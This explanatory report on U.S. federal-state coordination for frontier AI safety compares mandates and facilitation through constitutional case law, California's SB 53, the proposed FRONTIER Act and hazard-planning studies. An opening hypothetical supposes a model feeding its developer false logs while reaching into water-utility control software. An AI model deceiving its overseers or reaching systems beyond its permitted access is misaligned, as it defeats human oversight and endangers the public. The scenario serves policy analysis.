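# Federal-state coordination on frontier AI safety standards: mandates versus facilitation

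## What are mandates and facilitation, and what would states cooperate on?

Federal-state coordination on frontier AI safety means getting a national government and its states to act together on the risks of the most capable AI models. The national government has two broad approaches, mandates and facilitation. A mandate is a requirement that a higher government imposes on a lower one and backs with a sanction. Facilitation offers money, expertise, information, model laws or optional roles, which the lower government is free to decline. Writers on federalism call the lower government (a state, province or city) "subordinate" because of its position in the arrangement, though an American state also has its own sovereignty. Several U.S. states have passed frontier AI laws and Congress has not, so the choice between the two approaches is still open.

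A hypothetical case shows what federal and state governments would have to coordinate. A company in San Francisco finds that its newest model, which staff had been running internally, has been giving them false logs while gaining access to the control software of water utilities in a dozen states. Nobody has become ill so far.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a frontier AI developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate police or public safety authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Loss of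 control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury.

The Office must review the report, but SB 53 gives it no express power to inspect the company or test the model. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, and the law gives no one authority to order the model switched off. The Office or the Attorney General may forward the report to the federal government, but neither has to. On the 15-day track, no one has a duty to warn the dozen states whose water is at risk. Those states have the utility regulators, hospitals and police, but they may know nothing about the model.

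Frontier AI here means the most capable class of general-purpose models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, gave examples from eight developers, five of them American. Capability is harder to measure than training compute or company size, so statutes usually use those two instead. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

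Training compute is only a proxy for whether a model is at the frontier, so a model that experts consider "frontier" can fall well outside the statute. The eight examples include Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per parameter per token (a token is a word fragment). By that estimate, a model of this size would reach the statute's threshold of 10^26 operations only after about 520 trillion tokens, many times the largest training sets that developers had disclosed by then. Bommasani and colleagues accept that thresholds are often imperfect but think policymakers need them anyway.

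A frontier safety standard is a rule or norm on how developers assess, disclose, audit, report or reduce catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, a risk counts as "catastrophic" if one incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. The incident must involve a model that gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. "Standard" here includes a duty to publish a safety plan, and would also include a test that a model must pass before release.

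### The instruments

OpenStax's *3.3 Intergovernmental Relationships*, a chapter of a textbook on American government, describes grants as carrots and mandates as sticks. Congress cannot order every state legislature to pass a frontier AI law, which would be the most coercive mandate, because the anti-commandeering rule of American constitutional law forbids it. The most coercive option available is therefore preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The instruments below run roughly from most to least coercive, and the examples are hypothetical.

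| Instrument | How it works | A frontier AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling preemption | Federal law displaces state law on the subject, stricter state law included. | Congress sets incident-reporting duties for developers and bars every state from adding its own. |
| Floor preemption | Federal law displaces weaker state law and lets stricter law stand. | Developers everywhere must report within 72 hours, and a state may demand 24. |
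| Conditional preemption | A state may regulate if it meets federal standards; elsewhere the federal government regulates directly. | California keeps its own reporting office by adopting federal definitions, while the Commerce Department handles reports for states that decline. |
| Conditional grant | A state receives federal money only if it accepts stated terms. | A state gets money for AI investigators if it uses the federal incident form. |
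| Optional enforcement role | Federal law gives state officials powers that they may take up or leave. | A state attorney general signs up to receive incident reports and can then sue developers under the federal act. |
| Model law | A federal agency or a group of states drafts a text that legislatures may adopt, amend or ignore. | A federal agency publishes a model whistleblower law for AI company staff, and three states pass it. |
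| Technical help | Federal specialists lend their skill and leave the decision to the state. | Federal testers examine a model for a state attorney general who has nobody able to do it. |
| Information sharing | Governments pass on what they know. | The Commerce Department warns Ohio's emergency managers that a model has got into water-utility software. |

Congress is debating whether federal AI standards should be a ceiling or a floor for state rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would set a ceiling by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote the bill, cited the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois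 as examples of what the clause targeted. In November, Trahan released a new summary that changed the ceiling to a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The federal government has long used conditional preemption outside AI. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency sets air quality standards and the states write plans to meet them. If a state doesn't write an acceptable plan, the agency can write one. OpenStax classifies this as an unfunded mandate, but it could equally be called an offer, since a state can choose to leave the work to the federal government.

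Conditional grants are even harder to classify as mandates or facilitation. The same chapter that calls a grant a carrot also lists the suspension of grant money among the penalties for ignoring a mandate. A presidential order of December 2025 directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of its $42.5 billion in broadband funding from states whose AI laws it deemed onerous, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* recounts. A state could formally decline the money and keep its law, but one that had already planned its broadband programme around the money would probably see the condition as a threat. Kincaid (2010), in *State-federal relations*, used the term "cooperative coercion" for the mix of his own day, when federal aid had risen and communication had improved but federal officials still insisted that states follow federal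 priorities. Most real programmes combine mandates and facilitation, and it is better to ask how much a state would lose by refusing than which label a programme carries.

### Coercion and authorship

Arguments about preemption tend to conflate how a government obtains compliance, by coercion or by consent, with where the rule's content came from, Washington (top-down) or the states (bottom-up). The federal government can impose a rule that the states developed, though people who dislike federal overrides often talk as though an imposed rule must also be federally invented. All four combinations appear in American examples, though not all of them as enacted law.

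The broadband order is coercive and top-down. Federal officials decide which state laws are onerous, and the loss of money does the persuading.

SB 53 allows for the opposite case, in which the federal government writes the rule and a state chooses to accept it. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if it is substantially equivalent to the state's requirements or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated text meets California's reporting duty by doing so, and violates SB 53 if it doesn't. California could therefore penalize such a developer for not following federal guidance that the federal government could not itself enforce.

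Utah offers an example of consent with bottom-up content, in which a state chooses to adopt standards that another state developed. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, introduced HB 286 in 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a bill with the same 10^26 threshold, $500 million revenue threshold and 15-day reporting deadline that California had already enacted. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, and nobody in Washington had asked for it. The White House opposed the bill, which died in the Utah Senate. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended a similar approach, in which states try out new policies while working towards harmony across jurisdictions to limit the burden on developers.

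People overlook the last combination, in which federal law makes a state's rule mandatory. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk follows California's nearly phrase for phrase, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and much the same list of model conduct. As introduced, the bill would make California's rule national and stop California from adding to it. A state could object to that even if it agreed with the whole definition. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them in federal law. That would also give state rules federal force. If a mandate fails, then, the problem may be the compulsion or the rule itself, and one failure isn't enough to determine which.

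### Five things Washington might ask of a state

"Cooperation" is too vague a word until one knows the task. For frontier AI there are five candidates:

1. Adopt a standard, by passing a statute or by recognising a federal rule as good enough.
2. Refrain from adopting a different standard.
3. Share incident information with the federal government and with other states.
4. Enforce, which means investigating developers and taking them to court.
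5. Respond to emergencies, from protecting a water system to treating the injured.

Most of the attention in Washington goes to asking states not to adopt different standards, because a handful of companies sell the same frontier models in every state. A national clean-air policy, by contrast, needs work from every state because each has its own factories. Once California requires a developer to publish its safety plan, people in Ohio can read it too, so an identical Ohio law adds little beyond a second enforcer, while a different one may change the product or the paperwork for the whole country. In a release from Rep. Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Peters, a California Democrat and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised uniform standards as the alternative to a fifty-state patchwork, a view under which states cooperate by not regulating the subject themselves.

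This argument is persuasive only if someone else is overseeing the subject. Fiefia's reply, as Keith reports it, is that states stepped in because Congress had not acted. If states defer to a federal rule that does not exist or requires very little, they leave a gap in oversight.

The reporting, enforcement and emergency tasks require states to act, so a state that does nothing is failing to cooperate. If Washington ordered a model suspended, for example, officials in Ohio would still need to inspect the pumps there. The same conduct can therefore count as success or failure, depending on the task. When Utah's Senate let HB 286 die, someone who wanted a single national rule could count that as cooperation, while someone who wanted states to adopt a common frontier law would count it as a failure.

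The tasks also differ in how much commitment, capacity and authority they require of a state. Commitment is how far a government shares the aim before anyone compels it. Capacity is the staff, expertise, money and access to information that the job takes. Authority is the legal power to do the job and to bind the parties concerned. Holding back takes almost no capacity, but investigating a frontier developer takes a great deal, and a willing state may have nobody who can read the logs. In the water-utility case, Ohio has authority over its own utilities but lacks notice that something is wrong, which is what it needs most.

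Even a state that takes on a task may comply only procedurally, taking the required steps without making the effort needed to achieve the aim, which is substantive compliance. For example, an attorney general who opts in to receive federal incident reports and names a contact, but assigns nobody to read them, has complied only procedurally.

Developers can also meet a mandate with little effort. Staff of the California State Assembly wrote of an earlier version of SB 53 that it "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". The enacted law lists the topics that a large developer's safety framework must cover and penalises a developer that breaks its own framework, which, if anything, rewards modest promises. A company could publish a thin plan, follow it and face no penalty. The FRONTIER Act would check compliance and adequacy separately. A yearly audit would establish whether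 a large developer followed its own framework, and for the very largest developers a licensed outside body would also judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. Governments can penalise a missing document much more easily than a lack of effort, so a compliance rate that counts filings should be read with caution.

By the start of December 2026, Congress had passed no frontier AI statute. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats had won both chambers in November and that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to displace only less stringent state laws, a change her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not yet accepted. At the panel Keith covered on 1 December, a state legislator, an industry lobbyist and a privacy advocate disagreed about preemption, but all three doubted that a comprehensive federal law was close.

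## What can the federal government legally make states do?

If Congress passes a frontier AI law, it can command developers much more easily than states. Congress can override a state's law, pay a state to help, or take over work that a state declines. The anti-commandeering rule stops it from ordering a state legislature to pass a law or a state official to carry out a federal one. The Supreme Court developed the rule in three cases about radioactive waste, handguns and sports betting.

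### Three orders that failed

*New York v. United States* (1992) concerned low-level radioactive waste from places such as hospitals, laboratories and power plants. Only three states had disposal sites, and they no longer wanted to take other states' waste. Congress gave the other states deadlines for arranging their own disposal, with three incentives to meet them. States that met the deadlines received a share of the surcharges on imported waste. The existing sites could refuse waste from residents of states that fell behind. A state that still had no arrangement by 1996 would have to take ownership of the waste if its producer asked, and would be liable for damages if it didn't do so promptly.

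The Court upheld the first two inducements and struck down the "take title" provision. It reasoned that Congress could not transfer the waste to a state, because that would amount to forcing the state to subsidize the waste producers, and could not order the state to regulate. The Court concluded that Congress therefore could not make the state choose between the two. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor traced the rule to the Constitutional Convention of 1787, which gave Congress power over individuals because the earlier system of giving orders to states had worked badly.

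The Supreme Court rejected federal lawyers' argument that a sufficiently important national interest could justify an order to a state. Its ruling applies however strong the interest is, so even evidence that frontier AI could cause mass casualties wouldn't let Congress issue such an order.

*Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule from legislatures to officials. The Brady Act, a gun control law, ordered the chief law enforcement officer of each local jurisdiction to run background checks on handgun buyers until a national checking system was ready. Two county officers sued, and the Court held, five to four, that Congress could not make them run the checks, even temporarily. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, did not decide whether Congress may require states only to provide information, a question that would matter a great deal for incident reports.

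In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress can no more order a state to keep a ban than order it to pass one, because both orders control how its legislature votes. The case concerned a 1992 federal act that barred most states from authorising sports betting. New Jersey had repealed part of its own ban despite the act. The act's defenders argued that it did not commandeer states because it did not require them to do anything, but the Court called the distinction between requiring and forbidding action empty. A number of states legalised sports betting after the ruling, according to Teaching American History's *Printz v. United States*.

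Justice Samuel Alito gave three reasons for the rule in his *Murphy* opinion. Dividing power between governments protects individual liberty. Voters can tell whom to blame for a regulation when the government that wanted it also imposed it. And if Congress has to pay for its own programmes, it has a reason to weigh their costs. The last reason seems the most relevant to frontier AI, because a competent investigation needs scarce technical staff whom Congress might otherwise expect the states to find.

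### Why Congress can still override state law

Preemption and the kind of law *Murphy* forbade both stop states from passing laws they want, but they differ in whom the federal law regulates. For preemption to be valid, the Supreme Court requires that the federal law use a power the Constitution gives Congress and that it be best read as regulating private parties.

A federal law can be worded as an order to states but give rights to private companies. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 provided that no state shall "enact or enforce" any law on airline rates, routes or services, and the Court read it as giving airlines a right to run their business free of state rules on those subjects. The sports-betting provision gave betting companies no such right and put no restriction on them, so it could only have been directed at the states.

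Congress could stop California from enforcing the reporting duty in SB 53 by giving developers a right to follow only federal reporting rules. It could not order California to keep SB 53, and it could not have ordered Utah to pass HB 286.

A moratorium that blocked state AI laws without putting a federal safety rule in their place is a harder case. *Murphy* doesn't settle it, but the airline law, whose purpose was deregulation, suggests that a moratorium would probably survive if Congress drafted it as a freedom for developers. The anti-commandeering rule probably doesn't require a federal override to come with a federal safety standard, so anyone who wants that standard has to win it in Congress.

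States must also obey some federal orders. Congress may regulate a state that does the same thing as a private company, so a state university that trained a frontier model could face the same reporting duties as OpenAI. State courts must hear claims under federal law. If Congress let injured people sue developers under a federal act, Ohio's judges could not refuse to hear their cases merely because Ohio's legislature disliked the act.

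### Offers that a state may refuse

Congress has more latitude when states can decline to take part. The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 set federal standards for surface coal mines. To regulate its own mines, a state could submit a programme that met those standards. Otherwise, federal officials would regulate them at federal expense. Judges in Virginia and Indiana blocked parts of the Act, while judges in Tennessee and Iowa rejected similar constitutional challenges, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *High Court Pens Sweeping Endorsement of Surface Mining Law*. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Act in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981).

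Congress could have regulated every mine operator itself and left the states no role, so it could also offer them one. This reasoning is the basis of conditional preemption. If a state refused under the mining law, its mine operators dealt with federal inspectors, whereas under the take-title provision the state itself had to pay. A useful check on any new proposal is therefore to ask who bears the burden when a state declines.

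Conditional grants follow a different set of tests, which come mainly from *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). A federal law told the Transportation Secretary to withhold 5% of highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which sold weak beer to 19-year-olds, sued and lost. The opinion set out these requirements:

1. The spending must serve the general welfare, on which courts defer heavily to Congress.
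2. The conditions must be clear, so that a state knows what it is agreeing to.
3. The conditions must bear some relation to the purpose of the money.
4. The conditions must not require a state to do something that the Constitution separately forbids.
5. The pressure must not become compulsion.

For 25 years the fifth requirement was mostly theoretical. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), seven justices found that Congress had violated it in the Affordable Care Act. The Act expanded Medicaid, the joint federal-state health programme for people on low incomes, and a state that refused the expansion risked losing all its existing Medicaid money.

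Chief Justice John Roberts compared how much the states stood to lose. South Dakota had risked less than half of one percent of its budget. Medicaid accounted for over 20% of the average state's total budget, and federal money covered 50% to 83% of the cost, so refusing put more than 10% of that budget at risk. For a state that spends $100 billion a year, the first loss would be under $500 million and the second over $10 billion. The Court did not say where the limit lies between the two.

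Besides the amount of money at stake, Roberts objected that Congress was using money for the old programme to force states into the expansion, which he regarded as in effect a new programme. The Court's remedy was to let the federal government withhold only the expansion money. Congress would therefore be safer offering new money for AI incident work than threatening a grant that states already depend on.

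### What states and presidents can do without Congress

Where Congress has not legislated, states may regulate within limits that courts infer from Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce. Under this "dormant" Commerce Clause, a state may not favour its own businesses over those from outside the state. Courts also sometimes strike down a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

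*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) concerned a California law against selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. California imports nearly all its pork, so most of the farmers who had to change their pens were in other states. The producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if in practice it controls conduct in other states. All nine justices rejected that argument. The Court also dismissed, by five votes to four, the producers' claim that the law's burdens were excessive. The majority did not agree on why, and six justices left the test that balances a law's burdens against its benefits available for future cases.

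If New York required every company that offers a frontier model to New Yorkers to publish a safety plan, a San Francisco developer would probably write one plan for the whole country. Under *Ross*, that national effect wouldn't be enough to invalidate the law. New York would treat its own developers the same way, and the company could avoid the rule by not offering its model there. The developer could still argue that the burden was excessive, but it would need evidence about costs.

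New York's position is weaker if the model never leaves the developer's offices, as in the water-utility case. *Ross* was about goods sold in California, and Justice Neil Gorsuch distinguished an older case in which Illinois had tried to regulate dealings between outsiders with no connection to the state. New York could point to the danger to its water systems, but the Court did not decide in *Ross* whether danger without a sale is a sufficient connection. California's authority over a company in San Francisco is much clearer.

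Congress could easily remove most of this doubt. The Supreme Court noted in the waste case that Congress may let states burden interstate commerce in ways that would otherwise be unlawful, if it makes that intention unambiguous. A federal floor with a clause expressly approving stricter state rules for out-of-state developers would give states more legal authority without ordering them to use it.

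A president acting alone has much less power over state law. The Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law but doesn't mention presidential orders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), express preemption comes from the text of a federal statute or regulation. A regulation can preempt state law because Congress gave the agency power to issue it, and an executive order can do the same if it carries out a power Congress delegated. Without that delegation, there is no federal law for a state rule to conflict with.

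Congress has mostly not delegated this authority to agencies for frontier AI. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that agencies would need new legislation to require approval of frontier models. Executive Order 14365, the December 2025 order on state AI laws, can direct federal lawyers to sue and departments to use any discretion they already have over grants, but it cannot void SB 53. A president who adds a new condition to a grant also has a weaker legal basis than Congress would, because Congress holds the spending power and the states may have had no notice of the condition when they accepted the money.

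### Four drafts of one reporting law

Suppose Congress wants every state to receive incident reports from frontier developers and investigate them. Its staff prepare four drafts.

The first would require each state to set up an office to receive the reports and investigate every one. It would almost certainly fail at the first step, because *New York* bars such orders to legislatures and *Printz* bars them to attorneys general or emergency managers. Under *Murphy*, rephrasing the order as a ban on ignoring reports wouldn't help.

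A narrower order, requiring states to forward to Washington any incident reports they already hold, has a better chance of surviving in court. Scalia's opinion in *Printz* left open whether Congress can impose such reporting duties, and O'Connor's concurrence also treated purely ministerial ones as undecided. Staff who risk including this order should write it so that the rest of the act can stand without it. Most of the waste law stayed in force after *New York*, but in *Murphy* the Court struck down the whole sports-betting act because it thought the act's parts depended on one another.

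The second draft creates an AI incident fund, and any state that takes the money must run an investigating office. Courts would probably uphold this condition because it matches the purpose of the money and a state that refuses keeps all its existing funding. They could find it too vague if the act required "adequate cooperation" and left an agency to decide later what that meant. They could also find it unrelated to the funding if Congress attached it to highway money, or coercive if Congress attached it to Medicaid. In practice, some states may decline the money, and nobody would then investigate incidents there.

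The third draft uses conditional preemption. Developers everywhere must report, a state with a federally approved programme handles the reports within its territory, and the Commerce Department handles the rest. This should survive a constitutional challenge for the same reason the mining law did. Adding a penalty for states that refuse could still make the draft unconstitutional. For example, requiring a state without a programme to compensate the victims of any incident that nobody investigated would recreate the take-title provision.

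The draft also depends on the Commerce Department having investigators. Without them, a court might well uphold the law, but nobody would read the reports from non-participating states. A state that knew this might also feel less pressure to build its own programme, since local companies would have no federal inspectors to worry about.

The fourth draft lets a state attorney general register to receive reports and sue developers under the federal act. It doesn't order states to do anything, so the anti-commandeering rule doesn't apply. A developer might instead object, as Scalia did to the Brady Act in *Printz*, that the draft puts federal law in the hands of officers the president cannot control. That argument seems unlikely to succeed, because Congress has long let state attorneys general sue under federal laws such as the one on children's online privacy. State law is a more likely obstacle,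 since an attorney general may be unable to accept the role if the state legislature forbids it or won't fund it.

None of the drafts that would survive in court can guarantee that every state investigates. Congress presumably wants somebody to investigate every report, and the third draft comes closest to achieving that. It could also include the grants from the second draft and the right to sue from the fourth.

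### Does the right to refuse improve cooperation?

Legal scholar Roderick Hills defends the limits on practical grounds in *The Political Economy of Cooperative Federalism* (1998), arguing that the federal government should rely on states that volunteer rather than force those that refuse. If a state can refuse, federal officials have to bargain for its help, and they learn something about what the work costs from the price they pay. If they could force state agencies to do the work for free, they would tend to overuse them, and states would have less reason to build good agencies.

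On this argument, California has more reason to hire people who can read a frontier model's logs if it can later charge the federal government for their time or refuse a task it thinks pointless. The argument does not depend on the older idea that federal and state governments occupy separate spheres, which Hills rejects in his subtitle. The two governments can share work as long as states keep the right to refuse it.

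Justice Byron White's dissent in *New York* raises a difficulty with bargaining. The waste law was itself a bargain that the National Governors' Association had negotiated and brought to Congress. A New York official testified in support of it, and it gave the state seven more years of access to other states' disposal sites. New York sued to escape the penalty while it was still using those sites. White thought the state should be held to the agreement. O'Connor replied that state officials cannot give up the division of power because it exists to protect individuals.

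I find White's objection strong as a point about bargaining, whatever its merits as constitutional law. People bargain more readily when the other side can bind itself. If fifty governors agreed on a common system for AI incidents, Congress still could not enforce the deal by ordering the states to carry it out. An interstate compact, a formal agreement between states to which Congress consents, might solve this. Justice John Paul Stevens argued in a separate dissent that the take-title provision still bound the states that had joined compacts, because they had adopted it themselves. The majority did not hold this, but his argument suggests how willing states could make firmer promises to one another.

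Critics also say the rule will increase federal control. White called it the "ultimate irony" of *New York* that Congress would now have fewer incentives to leave local problems to local solutions. In *Printz*, Stevens warned that a national government unable to enlist state officials would build a bigger bureaucracy. Justice Stephen Breyer added that Germany, Switzerland and the European Union rely on member governments to carry out central laws, partly because they see this as less intrusive than sending central officials. Scalia answered that foreign practice was no guide to interpreting the American Constitution, which does not rebut Breyer's practical point.

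Events after the cases give neither side much support. The federal government opened its own background-check system in 1998, with an optional role for states, but the Brady Act had called for a national system from the start. Congress never replaced the take-title threat with the conditional versions White had suggested.

Whether the critics' prediction holds for frontier AI depends on the task. Companies that want one national rule would ask for preemption even without the anti-commandeering rule, because they want states not to regulate. The rule matters when Congress wants states to do work, such as investigating incidents, because Congress must then either pay them to do it or hire federal staff. The danger is that Congress does neither and passes only the preemption clause, which needs no appropriation.

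## Do mandates or cooperation work better in direct comparison?

A mandate got better results than a cooperative policy from local governments that did not share the higher government's aims, but the cooperative policy did at least as well with local governments that shared them. May and Burby (1996) found this in *Coercive versus cooperative policies* by comparing Florida's coercive policy for limiting damage from natural hazards with the cooperative policy of the Australian state of New South Wales.

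Hazard planning suits such a comparison because local governments often have reasons to resist it. May and Deyle (1998) point out in *Governing Land Use in Hazardous Areas with a Patchwork System* that land exposed to hazards is often very valuable because it has a view or fronts the water. Officials who have never been through a disaster tend to discount the risk, and even in places with past losses, other problems often come first. Local taxpayers can also pass some of the cost of a disaster to the federal treasury. A county that lets a developer build on a floodplain gains the houses without paying the full cost when they flood, so it may resist a state that wants fewer houses there.

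### Three programmes

May, Burby and colleagues (1996), in *Policy to Implementation*, single out Florida's 1985 growth management law for its detailed prescriptions for local plans and its relatively strong coercion. The state threatened sanctions against local governments that missed deadlines and could send back unacceptable plans for revision. It also offered some positive inducements.

New South Wales had already tried a firmer policy and dropped it. From 1977 the state government mapped the areas that would be covered by a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year, and applied much the same rules throughout each area. Opposition was weak until officials mapped large parts of Sydney that had not flooded since people built there. Residents believed the maps had lowered the value of their homes. Their pressure on the government grew just before the 1984 state election and led it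 to abandon the policy. The replacement gave local councils more responsibility, provided them with a manual and technical advice, and relied heavily on incentives to get them to plan.

New Zealand's national government adopted a third design in the Resource Management Act 1991. *Planning under a Co-operative Mandate* (Dixon, Ericksen and colleagues, 1997) describes how the Act required regional, city and district councils to prepare plans. Councils had to consider the effects of development and give everyone concerned a strong voice, but they could choose their own measures.

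The researchers call the New Zealand and New South Wales programmes cooperative, but this does not mean that councils could ignore them. May and Deyle explain that in a cooperative mandate, the higher government may prescribe a planning process but lets the lower one choose how to reach the goal, and offers money and expertise to make it more willing and able to do so. New Zealand's Act was therefore still a mandate, though a loose one, while New South Wales came closer to facilitation. None of the three cases shows what happens when a higher government only publishes advice.

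### Reluctant and willing governments

May and Burby looked separately at procedural and substantive compliance. Among local governments not committed to the state's objectives, the coercive policy produced higher rates of procedural compliance and greater effort to achieve the objectives themselves.

Reluctant governments in Florida made more effort overall than reluctant ones in New South Wales, so the coercion produced more than paperwork. This is the more surprising of the two results, because a county under threat could write the required plan, send it to the state capital and forget about it, as some probably did.

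Among committed governments, the cooperative policy achieved substantive results at least as good as those of the coercive one. A county that has mapped flood zones for years gains little from a deadline, and may be worse off if its staff have to rework a good local plan to fit the state's format. May and Deyle describe this as a "cookie-cutter" mentality, in which local governments concentrate on the state's deadlines and objectives at the expense of their own solutions. The weakness of cooperation is that some governments don't take part or don't follow the process, and the higher government has trouble correcting this.

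May and Burby did not conclude that either approach was better overall. They saw a dilemma for states, which have to push lagging local governments without overly restricting the leading ones. They also thought cooperative policies might do more to sustain local commitment in the long run, but a comparison over a few years cannot confirm that.

One way out of the dilemma is to make reluctant governments more willing. Burby and May took this up in *Intergovernmental Environmental Planning* (1998), again with data from Florida and New South Wales. Building local capacity improved the quality of plans, but they argued that plans also need local supporters. A higher government can create that support by making the public more aware of the problem, or by requiring local governments to plan with the people affected. The second approach is itself a mandate, because it requires a council to meet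 the residents downstream, who may then put more pressure on it than the state could.

According to May and Deyle, research by Burby and others implies that local governments' willingness to reduce risks depends more on community resources and political demands than on objective risk or past disasters. If state legislators are similar, evidence that frontier AI is dangerous may not be enough to make a reluctant legislature act unless people in the state also ask for it.

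### Florida's plans and New Zealand's

*Coercive and Cooperative Intergovernmental Mandates* (Berke, Dixon and Ericksen, 1997) compared regional plans in Florida and New Zealand. Florida's plans had a stronger fact basis (the information on which a plan rests) and stronger regulatory policies. New Zealand's plans had strong goals, though the Act did not require councils to make them very specific. The researchers credited New Zealand's approach with building political commitment below the national level and thought Florida could learn from it. They recommended combining the two approaches.

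Florida's programme already combined "strong but limited" coercion with financial support and technical capacity building. The better fact basis of its plans might owe more to the money and expertise than to the threats, since threats can motivate a planning office to produce a flood map but can't teach its staff how to make one. The comparison doesn't separate the two causes, so it doesn't justify crediting coercion with everything Florida's plans did well.

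New Zealand's councils received much less help than they had been led to expect. Ericksen, who led the New Zealand part of the three-country research, recounts in *Creating Flood Disasters* (2024) that the national government failed to provide the policy statement, environmental standards, guidance, technical assistance and funding it had promised. It also cut the budget of the new Ministry for the Environment, which was supposed to supply much of the guidance. Council staff soon lost their initial optimism.

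Berke, Crawford and colleagues (1999), in *Do Cooperative Environmental Planning Mandates Produce Good Plans?*, found the quality of New Zealand's regional and district plans "unimpressive". Clear legislative provisions, the way central government distributed information, and the councils' organisational capacity all had an important influence on quality. Regional councils had little influence on district councils' capacity or plans, so a national government that strengthens one tier can't assume that the benefits will reach the tier below.

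Most of the facilitation planned for New Zealand's councils never arrived, so New Zealand's results show more about the harm of omitting facilitation than about whether it works. A fairer test would have given the councils the help that Florida's local governments received, without Florida's sanctions.

New Zealand's earlier experience also suggests that making a task compulsory is not enough. Few councils wrote land use plans under a 1926 Act, so the government made the plans mandatory in 1953. By 1970 only 70% of councils had an operative district plan. Parliament tightened the rules in 1977, yet in 1983 a third of 103 flood-prone communities still had no flood maps in their plans. Developers and councils lobbied successfully to weaken the legislation, and councils had little to fear from central government if they ignored it. Florida's mandate differed from New Zealand's partly in what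 the law said and partly in whether anyone followed it up.

### The agency behind the mandate

American studies that compare several states give more evidence on that follow-up. *Making Governments Plan* (1997), by Burby, May and colleagues, compared local governments in states that did and did not require comprehensive land use plans. According to May and Deyle's summary of the results, local governments were more likely to write a plan when the state required one, and state mandates substantially improved the quality of plans and their attention to hazards. In states that required plans and then followed through, the plans had a better factual grounding, clearer goals and stronger policies.

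These results support mandates, and because they come from within one country, they avoid some of the differences that complicate comparing Florida with Australia. But May and Deyle conclude that state mandates produced marginal rather than widespread changes, because existing development and the interests behind it are hard to shift. In Florida, Deyle and Smith (1994) found that compliance varied substantially from place to place. Which requirements local governments met depended a good deal on choices made by the state agency, which tolerated many departures from the rules.

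A comparison of earthquake policy in California and Washington State similarly found that more local governments adopted measures to reduce earthquake risk in California, which had more mandates and a longer history of notable earthquakes. Even in California, compliance was uneven, and much of the shortfall was in carrying out measures that governments had already adopted.

May and Deyle think the most important influence on local attention to hazards is a state agency that is committed to the mandate and works hard to implement it. An indifferent state agency can make a well-drafted law ineffective, though researchers usually ask about commitment in the lower government. Agencies can also be short of resources. In Burby's (1995) study of erosion-control programmes in 20 states, administrators named low staffing and funding as the chief deficiencies. North Carolina let local governments enforce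 the state's erosion rules themselves, and Burby and Paterson (1993) found that they did so at least as well as the state.

*Mandate design and implementation* (May, 1993) examined state mandates on land use and development in California, Florida, North Carolina, Texas and Washington. The design of a mandate affected agencies' effort more readily than their regulatory style, which can range from formal and legalistic to informal and facilitative. Legislators also found a conciliatory style harder to foster than a legalistic one. An agency could make a strong effort even when the statute lacked coherence.

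The finding on style is discouraging for a federal AI office. Congress can give the office staff, deadlines and powers, which on May's evidence would probably increase its effort. Instructing it to treat states as partners would be less reliable. Officials who answer to congressional committees may fall back on requiring forms from states, because a missing form is easier to prove than a failure to be helpful.

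Lower governments also have their own ideas about how to meet a mandate. California's groundwater law requires local agencies that share a basin to coordinate. In *Not Whether to Coordinate, But How*, Milman, Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied how those agencies chose to do so. Concerns about their own autonomy took priority over other possible concerns, such as partners breaking their promises, costs falling unfairly, or the state penalising them for failing.

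An agency's wish to keep control over its own work can undermine the purpose of a mandate to coordinate. Binding joint decisions would protect the agency against unreliable partners, but it would give up some of that control. If several states had to run a common system for AI incidents, they might agree to exchange reports but insist on deciding separately how to respond. They would then be coordinating, though perhaps not in the way the mandate's drafters intended.

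### From the plan to the building site

Most of these studies measure plans or the effort governments put into their policies. A good plan reduces flood damage only if officials apply it when somebody asks to build, builders follow the conditions, and the conditions suit the next flood.

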